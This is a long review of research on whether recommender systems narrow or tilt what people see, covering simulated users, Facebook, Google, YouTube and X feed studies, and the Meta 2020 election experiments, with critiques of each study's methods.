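Their simulated users learn how much they enjoy an item only by trying it, which also tells them something about similar items. For example, four films are arranged in a ring, and each film's value has a correlation of 0.5 with that of each neighbour. Ana expects 0 from all of them, watches one and gets 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from each of its two neighbours and 0.125 from the film opposite, so she watches a neighbour next.

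If the first film disappoints her and she gets −0.5, she expects −0.25 from the neighbours and −0.125 from the film opposite. The film opposite now looks better, but she is also less certain about it. The variance of her estimate is 0.94 for that film and 0.75 for the neighbours. In the model, a user values a film at

expected value − ½ × γ × variance

where γ measures her dislike of risk. If γ is above 4/3, she goes on watching films like the one that disappointed her, because at least she knows what to expect.

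In the full simulation, each user tried 20 of 200 items. Without recommendations, each user's consecutive choices grew more similar over time, and more so for users who disliked risk. Recommendations reduced this narrowing but made different users' choices more alike, because everyone received the same information about which items people in general value. Among users without recommendations who did not mind risk, those with more varied consumption tended to be less satisfied, because they had moved on after disappointments.

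The optimistic result for individual range depends on the simulated recommender being given, from the start, how much people in general value each item and passing that information on to users. It does not learn from clicks, so the model contains no feedback loop. In the Spotify podcast experiment, Holtz and colleagues found the reverse of both simulated effects, as individual range narrowed and listeners became less alike. However, their comparison group had a popularity list, while the simulation's comparison group had no help.

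### Simulated shoppers with a language model behind them

Researchers have begun to replace such formulas with language models that simulate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built about 4,900 simulated shoppers from Amazon reviews of office products and about 19,400 from reviews of toys. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper saw five products and chose one, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the choices. They tested four recommenders. SASRec and Mamba4Rec score items directly, while TIGER and OneRec are generative and produce a short sequence of codes that identifies an item, with the broadest code first.

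In most of the tests, each shopper saw a shrinking variety of categories, and the variety usually fell faster with the systems that score items. Results on other measures were more mixed. In the table, overlap and the Gini coefficient describe the products that shoppers saw, not the ones they chose.

| Recommender | Overlap after 15 cycles, office products | Overlap after 15 cycles, toys | Gini coefficient for toys, first and last cycle |
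|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598, 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569, 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933, 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903, 0.916 |

For office products, the generative systems kept shoppers more distinct. For toys, OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four, and both generative systems spread exposure less evenly than the others throughout. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative systems are generally less prone to narrowing, but their results support this more strongly for category variety than for the other measures. They also found narrowing within the generative systems. In the office products test, TIGER's ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of its recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. TIGER still varied the later codes, so it was recommending different products from fewer broad areas.

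Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not calibrate their shoppers against real ones, so they warn against treating the effect sizes as real-world estimates. The shoppers also had to choose one of the five products in every cycle. They could not search, refuse everything or leave, as a real person might do to interrupt the loop.

Even when simulated users can stop browsing, they may not do it as people would. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised the activity setting of simulated film viewers who had a low one, without changing their tastes. On lists where nine in ten items were poor matches, viewers in one widely used simulator went from looking at 1.0 page to 3.9, and their satisfaction scores more than doubled. By contrast, more active real users of the film site MovieLens give lower ratings on average. It is hard to say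 whether this flaw exaggerates narrowing or hides it, because simulated users who accept almost anything will confirm whatever the system has chosen but may also broaden its data by clicking on poor matches. In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) add that current simulated users generally fail to capture fatigue, mood and changing preferences, which are central to Knight's argument.

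The same problem affects a surprising result about exploration. Feng and colleagues replaced part of each recommendation list with random items and recalculated their ratio of the categories that explorers and followers see. The ratio was lowest when about 30% of the list was random, which they read as the most severe bubble, and returned to its original level only at about 70%. They conclude that a little randomness does not help, but in the two-topic example, making even a twentieth of the feed random prevents one topic from taking over completely.

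But random items can lower the ratio even when both groups see more categories, because the followers start with less variety and so gain proportionally more. A completely random recommender also scored 1.35 instead of the expected 1, probably because the researchers gave the explorers the highest activity setting, so they browsed further and saw more. The simulated users also rated films more generously than real users did, giving one or two stars to 5.5% of films, compared with 16.4% for real users.

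### Simulated viewers on real video apps

*PersonaAct* tests real platforms with simulated viewers. The researchers recorded two people watching a total of 1,719 short videos, interviewed each person with an automated agent, and trained a model to imitate how long each one watched. They then had the two imitations, Persona A and Persona B, use new accounts on Bilibili and counted the different categories in every run of 50 videos. After 800 interactions, the number of categories had fallen by 20% for Persona A and 40% for Persona B.

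A new account has no history, so a platform has to start with a broad mix, which will narrow somewhat as soon as the platform learns anything. The paper reports no control account, such as one that watches each video for a random time, so we can't tell how much of the fall was a response to the personas' tastes. The imitation was also rough. Its predictions of Persona A's watching times were off by 5.1 seconds on average, when half of that person's views lasted 5 seconds or less. For Persona B the average error was 19.1 seconds, the same as for a language model without the training. With only two personas, we can't tell from the gap between 20% and 40% what kind of viewer ends up with a narrower feed.

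Simulated accounts can also give a platform misleading signals. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), an audit that used simulated teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, lists how such accounts differ from real users. They have no real friends or long history on the app, their sessions are less erratic, and the platform is more likely to identify them as bots and change what it shows them.

*PersonaAct* also tested whether the feed would change when a viewer's behaviour changed. After 400 interactions, each persona reversed its behaviour for another 400, skipping what it would have watched longest and watching what it would have skipped. The researchers scored the change in the mix of categories from 0, for an identical mix, to 1, for no categories in common. Persona A scored 0.34 on Bilibili, 0.29 on Douyin and 0.27 on Kuaishou, and Persona B scored 0.27, 0.11 and 0.24. A low score may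 mean that the platform was slow to respond or that the reversed behaviour sent a weak signal. Two samples from an unchanged feed would also differ a little, and the paper gives no baseline for that difference.

On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of Persona A's feed to 6.25% after the reversal, and seven of the ten most common categories were new to the top ten. Before the reversal, comedy was the largest category, and science was second with only 7%. That feed was much less concentrated than one in which a single topic takes up 88%, though Bilibili has far more than two topics.

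## The filter bubble claim, premise by premise

The filter bubble is the best-known claim that software narrows what real people see. It began as a worry about politics and news, and most of the evidence for and against it concerns those subjects.

### Where the idea came from

In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined the "Daily Me", a newspaper whose contents software would choose to suit a single reader. Negroponte liked the prospect, but Cass Sunstein warned against it in *Republic.com* (2001). By the second edition, in 2007, he was warning that the internet makes it easier for people to shut themselves into "information cocoons" and "echo chambers", as Messing recounts in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. In Sunstein's account, people do most of the filtering themselves.

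Eli Pariser, a former head of the American campaign group MoveOn.org, blamed the software in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). His best-known example, retold by Goel (2013) in *Popping the Filter Bubble*, was his own Facebook feed. Posts from his conservative friends had begun to disappear, and Pariser attributed this to an algorithm that had inferred from his clicks that he leaned left. He had not asked for the change and noticed it only because he missed the posts.

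Early objections included a January 2012 Slate article that presented a Facebook study of 250 million users as proof that the online echo chamber did not exist.

### Five terms and one reader

People often use "filter bubble" interchangeably with several other terms. Suppose Ruth gets all her news from three email newsletters whose writers support her party. She picked them herself, and every subscriber receives the same text. If a friend sent her an article from the other side, she would read it with an open mind.

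| Term | Meaning | Does it fit Ruth? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective exposure | People's own tendency to choose congenial or familiar material | Yes |
| Information cocoon | Sunstein's term for a diet of only what people choose and find comforting | Yes |
| Epistemic bubble | The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for a network that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident | Yes |
| Echo chamber | A group whose members mostly hear views they already share; for Nguyen, one whose members also learn to distrust outsiders | No, she belongs to no such group and doesn't distrust outsiders |
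| Filter bubble | A narrowed set of information produced by personalisation, without the person's having chosen it | No, no software adapts to her |

Nguyen's distinction affects the remedy. He argues that people can leave an epistemic bubble simply by coming across what they were missing. Members of an echo chamber may dismiss the same material when they hear it, because they have learned not to trust its source.

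If Ruth then cancels the newsletters and reads a feed that has stopped showing her one party's posts because she spends more time on the other's, she is in both a filter bubble and an epistemic bubble. Her case also fits selective exposure, since the feed's selections are based on her behaviour. One researcher could attribute the narrowing to Ruth and another to the software, and both would be partly right.

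### The argument in four steps

Pariser's worry amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems show different people different things.
2. Each person's selection is less varied than what that person would otherwise see.
3. People do not make up for this elsewhere.
4. So they end up with a narrower view of the world.

The first premise could be true without any narrowing, since two people may have entirely different feeds that are each as varied as a good newspaper. The second is the hardest to test because it requires a comparison with something that did not happen. The third concerns everything a person reads and watches, so no study of a single platform can settle it. Even if all three are true, the conclusion holds only if a narrower selection leaves people knowing less or thinking differently, which researchers test in separate experiments.

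### Whether people see different things

On a social network the first premise is true almost by design, because people follow different accounts. Search engines are a better test, since two people with opposite politics can search for the same thing.

Robertson, Green and colleagues studied volunteers' Google searches around the American elections of 2018 and 2020 (*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, 2022 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2023). The volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results pages they saw. It collected 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which news sites they visited, whether through Google or not.

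Each news site's score runs from −1, if only Democrats on Twitter shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. The partisan gap is the average score for strong Republicans minus the average for strong Democrats.

| Partisan gap | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in the Google results people saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites people followed from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites people visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

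In 2020, the gap between the parties in the Google results people saw was comparable to the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in the news they visited overall was comparable to the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. In both years, Google's results differed by party less than a third as much as people's news visits did.

Personalisation may explain little of even that small gap, because people type different queries. In 2020, for example, strong Republicans saw slightly different results from independents, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for search terms. Strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning results than independents did, by 0.06 points in 2020 and 0.09 in 2018, after the same adjustment. Strong Democrats showed no such difference from independents.

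Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that, because they scored whole websites, they would not have noticed if Google had shown Republicans and Democrats different stories from the same newspaper. They also collected only first pages of results on desktop computers.

The studies reviewed in *Novelty in News Search* found that Google's results concentrate on a few news sources. If so, Google limits the range of sources that its whole audience sees, which is nearly the opposite of a filter bubble, where each person sees something different.

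### What Facebook's ranking removes

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) comes closer to testing the second premise, because it compares the stories in a person's feed with the stories their friends shared. It covers 10.1 million American users who stated a political leaning on their profiles, over six months from July 2014, and 226,000 stories about subjects such as politics and world affairs. The researchers judged each story's leaning by the average leaning of the people who shared it, and called a story cross-cutting if it leaned the opposite way from the user.

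They found that ranking made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely than a congenial one to reach a liberal's feed, and 5% less likely to reach a conservative's. Liberals were then 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a congenial one, and conservatives 17% less likely. These percentages compare the chances for the two kinds of story, so they do not give the share of the feed that comes from the other side. The first two rows of the table are the study's figures for that share. The last two are approximations that apply the reductions in turn to the friends' figures and treat neutral stories as congenial.

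| Share of stories that came from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If people saw stories shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Stories that friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| Stories in the feed, after ranking | about 23% | about 34% |
| Stories people clicked on | about 21% | about 30% |

For liberals, by far the largest drop comes from having friends who share few conservative stories. Ranking lowers each group's share by one or two percentage points. So the second premise holds for Facebook's ranking in 2014, but the effect was small.

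The paper's summary says that people's choices limited cross-cutting content more than the algorithm did. That is true of conservatives but not of liberals, for whom ranking had the slightly larger effect. Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015) accepts that the algorithm's effect was modest and objects mainly to the framing. All three researchers worked for Facebook, and the comparison makes the company's ranking look less to blame. Pariser similarly argued, in a reply that Gizmodo carried, that an effect nearly as strong as people's own avoidance of opposing views is "a pretty big deal".

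Comparing the effects of the algorithm and of choice also assumes that the two are separate. Facebook's ranking took account of which websites a person had clicked on before, so part of its effect reflects earlier choices. People could also click only on what the ranking had left in. The Society Pages objected more broadly that research like this often presents a site's design as simply giving users what they want.

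Other critics objected to the sample. One, in *Noema*, complained that the paper drew sweeping conclusions from a politically engaged 4% of Facebook's users. In a follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the researchers put the sample at 25% of a smaller group, active American adults. They agreed that people who state a leaning use Facebook more and are more often men. Within the sample, people with weaker leanings had more cross-cutting content at every stage. The study therefore probably understates how mixed an ordinary user's feed was, but that doesn't mean it misjudges the effect of ranking.

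Two misreadings of this study have circulated. The journal's own summary says that ranking removed roughly 15% of cross-cutting news and that people clicked on 70% less of it, but neither figure matches the article. The article also reports that people clicked on 7% of the hard news in their feeds, which Pariser's reply misstates as only 7% of what people click on being hard news.

### The same question, story by story

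*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison for the 2020 election with data on 208 million American users. It found high segregation and a large set of sources with an almost entirely conservative audience, which had no liberal equivalent. Most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false circulated there. Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) reported that the segregation appeared mostly in Pages and Groups, which people follow or join.

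Ranking did not raise segregation on average when counted by story, but Messing adds that this average combines two small opposite effects. Ranking slightly increased segregation for stories shared by users and Pages, consistent with the 2015 result, and reduced it for stories shared in Groups. Feeds also contained more liberal material than conservatives' friends had shared. A filter bubble should show each side more of its own news, so this result fits the theory for liberals but not for conservatives.

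Later research that measured the slant of individual stories instead of whole websites has produced the best evidence for the view that the sceptics went too far. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on articles rated by experts, then used it to score about a million political articles published in 2019 by the 100 or so most-visited American news outlets. The model's scores correlated at 0.71 with the experts' ratings on articles kept out of its training. About 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets rather than between them, so a Democrat and a Republican can both read *The New York Times* and mostly see different columnists.

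The researchers combined these scores with Facebook's counts of clicks and calculated

polarisation index = (average slant of articles Republicans click − average slant of articles Democrats click) / 5

where slant runs from −2.5 (left) to 2.5 (right), so that the index would be 1 if each side read only the most extreme articles on its own side and 0 if the two sides' averages were equal. The index was 0.16. That looks small, but the underlying gap in slant was 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average slant, as most earlier studies had done, the index fell to 0.10. Earlier studies therefore missed about a third of the gap.

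They also calculated the index for articles that people saw in their feeds. It was 0.13, which is 83% of the index for clicks when calculated from unrounded figures. If people had clicked at random on what Facebook showed them, their reading would have been almost as divided as it was.

The sceptics' critics are right that most of the division in what people see is already in their feeds before anyone clicks. This is compatible with people's choices mattering more than the algorithm, because a feed depends on a person's friends, the pages she follows and her past clicks as well as the ranking. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that if feeds had simply contained what friends shared, the division would still have been at least 60% of its actual size. The rest includes the effect of followed pages as well as ranking, so ranking added at most 40%. The sceptics are therefore also right that most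 of the division would exist without the ranking.

### Bots that stop following a person

Much of what people see on YouTube comes from strangers, unlike on Facebook in 2014, so there is no list of friends' posts to compare with the feed. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared real people's viewing with viewing that followed only the recommendations.

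The researchers selected the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose browsing was recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Most were heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare in the panel, and the rest watched almost only centrist news. For each history, four automated accounts watched the person's first 60 videos in sequence, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Another always clicked the top recommendation beside the video, and the other two picked at random, one from that sidebar and one from the homepage.

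The accounts that followed recommendations viewed less partisan content than the account that followed the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew as the person's own viewing became more extreme. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on the researchers' scale of partisanship. Twenty such videos would add 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of the scale's standard deviation of 0.08. The results were similar for far-left viewers.

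In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after the accounts had watched 30 to 40 of the new videos. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for accounts with a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not draw these viewers towards more extreme politics during the experiments in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about the second premise. The researchers measured how partisan the videos were, not how varied, so a run of 60 videos about fishing would score as perfectly moderate. The real people had also been seeing recommendations all along, so the experiment compares a person who sometimes follows recommendations with an account that always does. It doesn't show what somebody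 would watch without any recommendations. If years of recommendations had shaped a viewer's taste, the method would count that taste as the viewer's own preference.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues mention other limits. They compressed months of viewing into two or three days, studied only desktop users and gave all of a channel's videos the same score. Their results also do not cover YouTube before 2019, when it changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline material.

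### The rest of the news diet

The third premise is that people do not make up for a narrow selection elsewhere. In the Google study, news visits overall were more partisan than the search results, so strong partisans did not use the rest of the web to balance what Google showed them. But Google's results were not especially partisan, so if anything, search could have balanced the rest of their news reading.

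*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured how politically mixed the audiences of news sites were. The researchers placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and calculated the variance among visitors to each site. The variance averaged 2.92 for visits without Google and 3.59 for visits through Google Search, so search brought sites a more mixed audience on average. That doesn't prove that any one reader saw a wider range of news, because a site can have a mixed audience made up of people who read little else.

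Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, used Americans' browsing histories to look at individual readers. The articles people reached through social media and search engines differed more from person to person than the articles they reached directly. But social media and search engines also led people to more material from the side they liked less. People mostly got their news by going straight to the home pages of their favourite outlets, which were typically mainstream. Flaxman, Goel and Rao scored each outlet as a whole, so they would have missed the sorting within outlets that Braghieri and colleagues found.

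Braghieri and colleagues made a similar comparison with scores for individual articles. Reading sessions that began on social media were only slightly more polarised than those that began on an outlet's home page. On home pages, Democrats and Republicans chose different outlets but read similarly slanted articles within each. On social media, they also read differently slanted articles from the same outlet.

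*Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise and colleagues, 2022) found that a much larger share of Americans had one-sided news diets on television than online. Personalisation cannot explain the one-sided television diets, because cable channels show every viewer the same schedule. The study's data end in 2019, however. By 2025, according to Braghieri and colleagues, about 54% of American adults said in a survey that they got news from social media, for the first time exceeding the share who got it from television.

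People also carry their preferences from one service to another. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research on the closure of Parler, a social network popular with the American right. It found that Parler's users consumed about as much conspiratorial material as before, because they found it elsewhere. The third premise is therefore largely true of the most partisan people, though most likely because they do not want more variety. That supports Sunstein's version of the worry better than Pariser's.

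### Who still finds bubbles

Many researchers report filter bubbles, and some of their evidence is sound. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier YouTube audits found ideologically biased recommendations when an account or a volunteer followed them blindly. The results from the counterfactual bots are compatible with those audits, because a partisan viewer's recommendations can lean to one side and still lean less than the viewer does. The feeds of *PersonaAct*'s simulated viewers on Bilibili also narrowed, but in subjects such as comedy and science, which the political studies do not cover.

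Reviews that find filter bubbles differ in what they count as one. Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023), in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, conclude that the literature contains evidence of filter bubbles, and attribute the bubbles to several kinds of bias. They treat "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as two disciplines' names for much the same thing, and extend the idea to recommenders that favour bestsellers. But a recommender that sends everybody to the same bestsellers makes people more alike, which is hard to reconcile with a separate bubble for each person.

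*Trap of Social Media Algorithms* (2025) reviews 30 studies relevant to young people and reports that algorithms consistently make what users see more ideologically uniform. A third of the studies are audits and another 17% are simulations. Neither method observes what a young person reads in a week, so half of the evidence bears on at most the first two premises. Twelve of the studies also lacked data over time, which are needed to test a claim about gradual narrowing.

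Surveys get closer to people's experience but don't record what their feeds contain. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, questioned 451 Romanian Facebook users before the 2025 presidential election. The largest of the three groups they identified was younger people who understood that an algorithm selects their posts and still showed strong confirmation bias, so knowing about the algorithm may not protect people from it. But respondents only rated statements, such as whether the opinions in their feed reinforce their beliefs, and people with strong beliefs might agree with that whatever their feed contains. Of the 6,625 people who opened the questionnaire, under 7% finished it, and the researchers dropped a set of questions on echo chambers because the answers were inconsistent.

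### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Some of the disagreement would disappear if researchers used the same definitions. Hartmann and colleagues deliberately use "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles too, partly because Sunstein himself included algorithms in later work, so by their definition a Facebook network of like-minded friends counts as an echo chamber. Bakshy and colleagues and Braghieri and colleagues agree that Facebook users see a divided selection of news, and that friends account for much of the division. They differ mostly on whether to describe that division as the result of people's choices or of the feed.

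Similarly, recommendations moderated politics in the YouTube bot tests and narrowed the range of subjects for the Bilibili personas, but these results are compatible because one system could do both to the same person.

Other disagreements are about facts. The small effect of ranking that Bakshy and colleagues found in 2014 may have grown, shrunk or reversed since, and the 2020 figures differ between Groups and other sources. Nobody has yet published a story-by-story count for Google results like the one for Facebook. Most of the studies here are American, and several cover only desktop computers, although many people now read news on their phones.

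The largest gap in the evidence concerns newer feeds. In the Facebook studies, researchers could compare the feed with a pool of posts from friends, pages and groups, and most of the separation was already in the pool. Instagram's Reels and TikTok's For You feed draw mainly on accounts the viewer does not follow, so the software selects from nearly everything on the platform. Friends supply almost none of the posts in these feeds, so the finding that friends matter more than ranking may not apply to them.

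## Whether political feeds narrow what people see or tilt it

Tilt shifts everybody's selection in the same direction. A feed can favour one side of politics without making anyone's selection less varied, so a study that measures only narrowing can miss tilt. Suppose six in ten of the political posts Ruth sees are liberal and the rest are conservative, and a change in the ranking reverses the proportions. The effective number of political sides in her feed is 1.96 before and after the change, because it is calculated from entropy, which depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which side has the larger one. But if a liberal post counts as −1 and a conservative post as 1, the average slant of her feed moves from −0.2 to 0.2.

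Measures of polarisation, the distance between political camps, can miss tilt too. If a feed moves the average liberal from −0.5 to −0.4 on an opinion scale and the average conservative from 0.5 to 0.6, both move right but stay as far apart as before.

### What X's algorithm adds and removes

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. "Following" was chronological, while "For you" used an algorithm that reordered posts from the accounts a user followed, hid some of those posts and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues compared the two feeds in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Several hundred American users installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, and the researchers labelled the posts with a language model.

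| Share of all posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative, from any account | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal, from any account | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The algorithm tilted political posts to the right both for Democrats and for Republicans and Independents. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. Among Republicans and Independents, it was 52.4% and 54.2%. If we treat each group's average as a single feed, the effective number of political sides rises from 1.23 to 1.36 for Democrats and stays at about 2 for the others. By this measure, the algorithm made Democrats' political posts slightly more mixed. But averages can hide one-sided individual feeds,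 and the algorithm boosted activists from each group's own side more than those from the other.

The algorithmic feed reduced news much more than it tilted politically. Posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets fell by more than half. The range of account types also narrowed somewhat, with the effective number, counting official and other accounts as well, falling from 3.8 to 3.4.

Gauthier and colleagues did not establish why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, therefore suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the tilt is a by-product of ranking by engagement. He adds that the same method could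 favour the other side in another country. An owner's preferences could also contribute to the tilt. The data were collected after Elon Musk bought the company, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he did.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

To find out whether the feed changed opinions, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. About 76% already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so some people switched and others kept the one they had, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

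| Result after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
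| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The fair comparisons are between the first two columns and between the last two. Switching the algorithm on moved people's answers to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The effects are real but imprecisely estimated, because only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for instance, could be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points.

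Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.017 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The reported P-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the change would be about −0.12, well outside that range.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. This is what we would expect from tilt. The shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. If so, the two sides ended up further apart on these issues without disliking each other more. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test these group differences reliably.

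The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people continuing to follow accounts that the algorithm had introduced to them. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists, but not liberal ones. As a result, even with the algorithm off, their chronological feeds would contain a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

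This explanation also fits the table, where only the people who never used the algorithmic feed differ from the rest. But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect rather than observing it. The people who had originally chosen the chronological feed were also older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of the asymmetry.

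### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The best-known evidence that feeds do not change political attitudes comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American election. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed from late September to late December. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that these users spent less time on the platforms but showed no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or knowledge of the election.

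On Facebook, posts from like-minded sources, meaning friends, Pages and groups that share the user's political leaning, made up 53.7% of the algorithmic feed and 48.1% of the chronological one. Posts from sources on the opposite side made up 20.7% and 18.7%. The algorithm therefore showed more from both sides and less from the middle, but both feeds had about 2.6 like-minded posts for every opposing one.

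The average share of like-minded content in people's feeds cannot show whether an algorithm tilts them toward one side. If the algorithm shows everybody more conservative posts, like-minded content rises for conservatives and falls for liberals, and the two changes can cancel out in the average.

In a second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of the 23,377 participants. The like-minded share of their feeds fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from the other side rose to 27.9%, but posts from politically mixed sources increased more. When people in the treated group saw like-minded posts, they were more likely than the control group to click on, like or share them.

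After three months, Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about the size of the shift on X. One likely reason for the lack of effect is that only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw was about politics. Another is that people rarely change their minds in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

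The dispute about these experiments is over the feed used for comparison. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, and they argue that the break-glass changes probably caused much of the fall.

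For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's count by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown roughly 78, and the gap between the feeds would have been about 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the changes overlapped with only the last seven or so of the experiment's thirteen weeks. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

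Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not widely discussed them. Meta said it had been forthcoming. The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. It also limits what the finding of no effect on attitudes can show, because Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. It matters less for the study by Nyhan and colleagues, in which both groups had algorithmic feeds and so presumably received the emergency changes.

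### Changing only the politics of the recommendations

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. In the Guess experiment, the chronological feed contained less material from like-minded sources but more from untrustworthy ones, and the two changes could have had opposite effects on attitudes. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* and designed experiments to avoid the problem.

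In one experiment, 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States used a news site about migration built for the study. Five times, each person chose an article from six suggestions and read it. One recommender suggested articles that people with similar politics had rated highly, along with articles similar to the person's earlier choices. A balanced version drew half of its suggestions from articles that people with different politics had liked. A third group received random articles.

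In both countries, the like-minded recommender slightly increased ideological polarisation, measured by how far a person's views on migration lay from the midpoint of the scale. For somebody at the political centre, the estimated increase was about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with random articles. The estimated effect was smaller towards the political extremes, and Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the recommender polarised only moderates. That conclusion is tentative because the difference between moderates and others was not statistically significant in either country. The like-minded recommender did not increase affective polarisation in either country.

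The balanced recommender lowered affective polarisation among moderates in Germany and raised it among people with extreme views, but had no significant effect in the United States. People's own choices of what to read partly offset the balance. With the balanced recommender, an average of 4.4 of the five articles that left-wing Americans read were ones that people with similar politics had liked, compared with 4.5 with the like-minded recommender. Only right-wing participants read clearly fewer such articles with the balanced version.

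This experiment would also miss tilt, because someone who moves from a neutral view of migration to a slightly hostile one gets the same polarisation score as someone who becomes slightly more welcoming.

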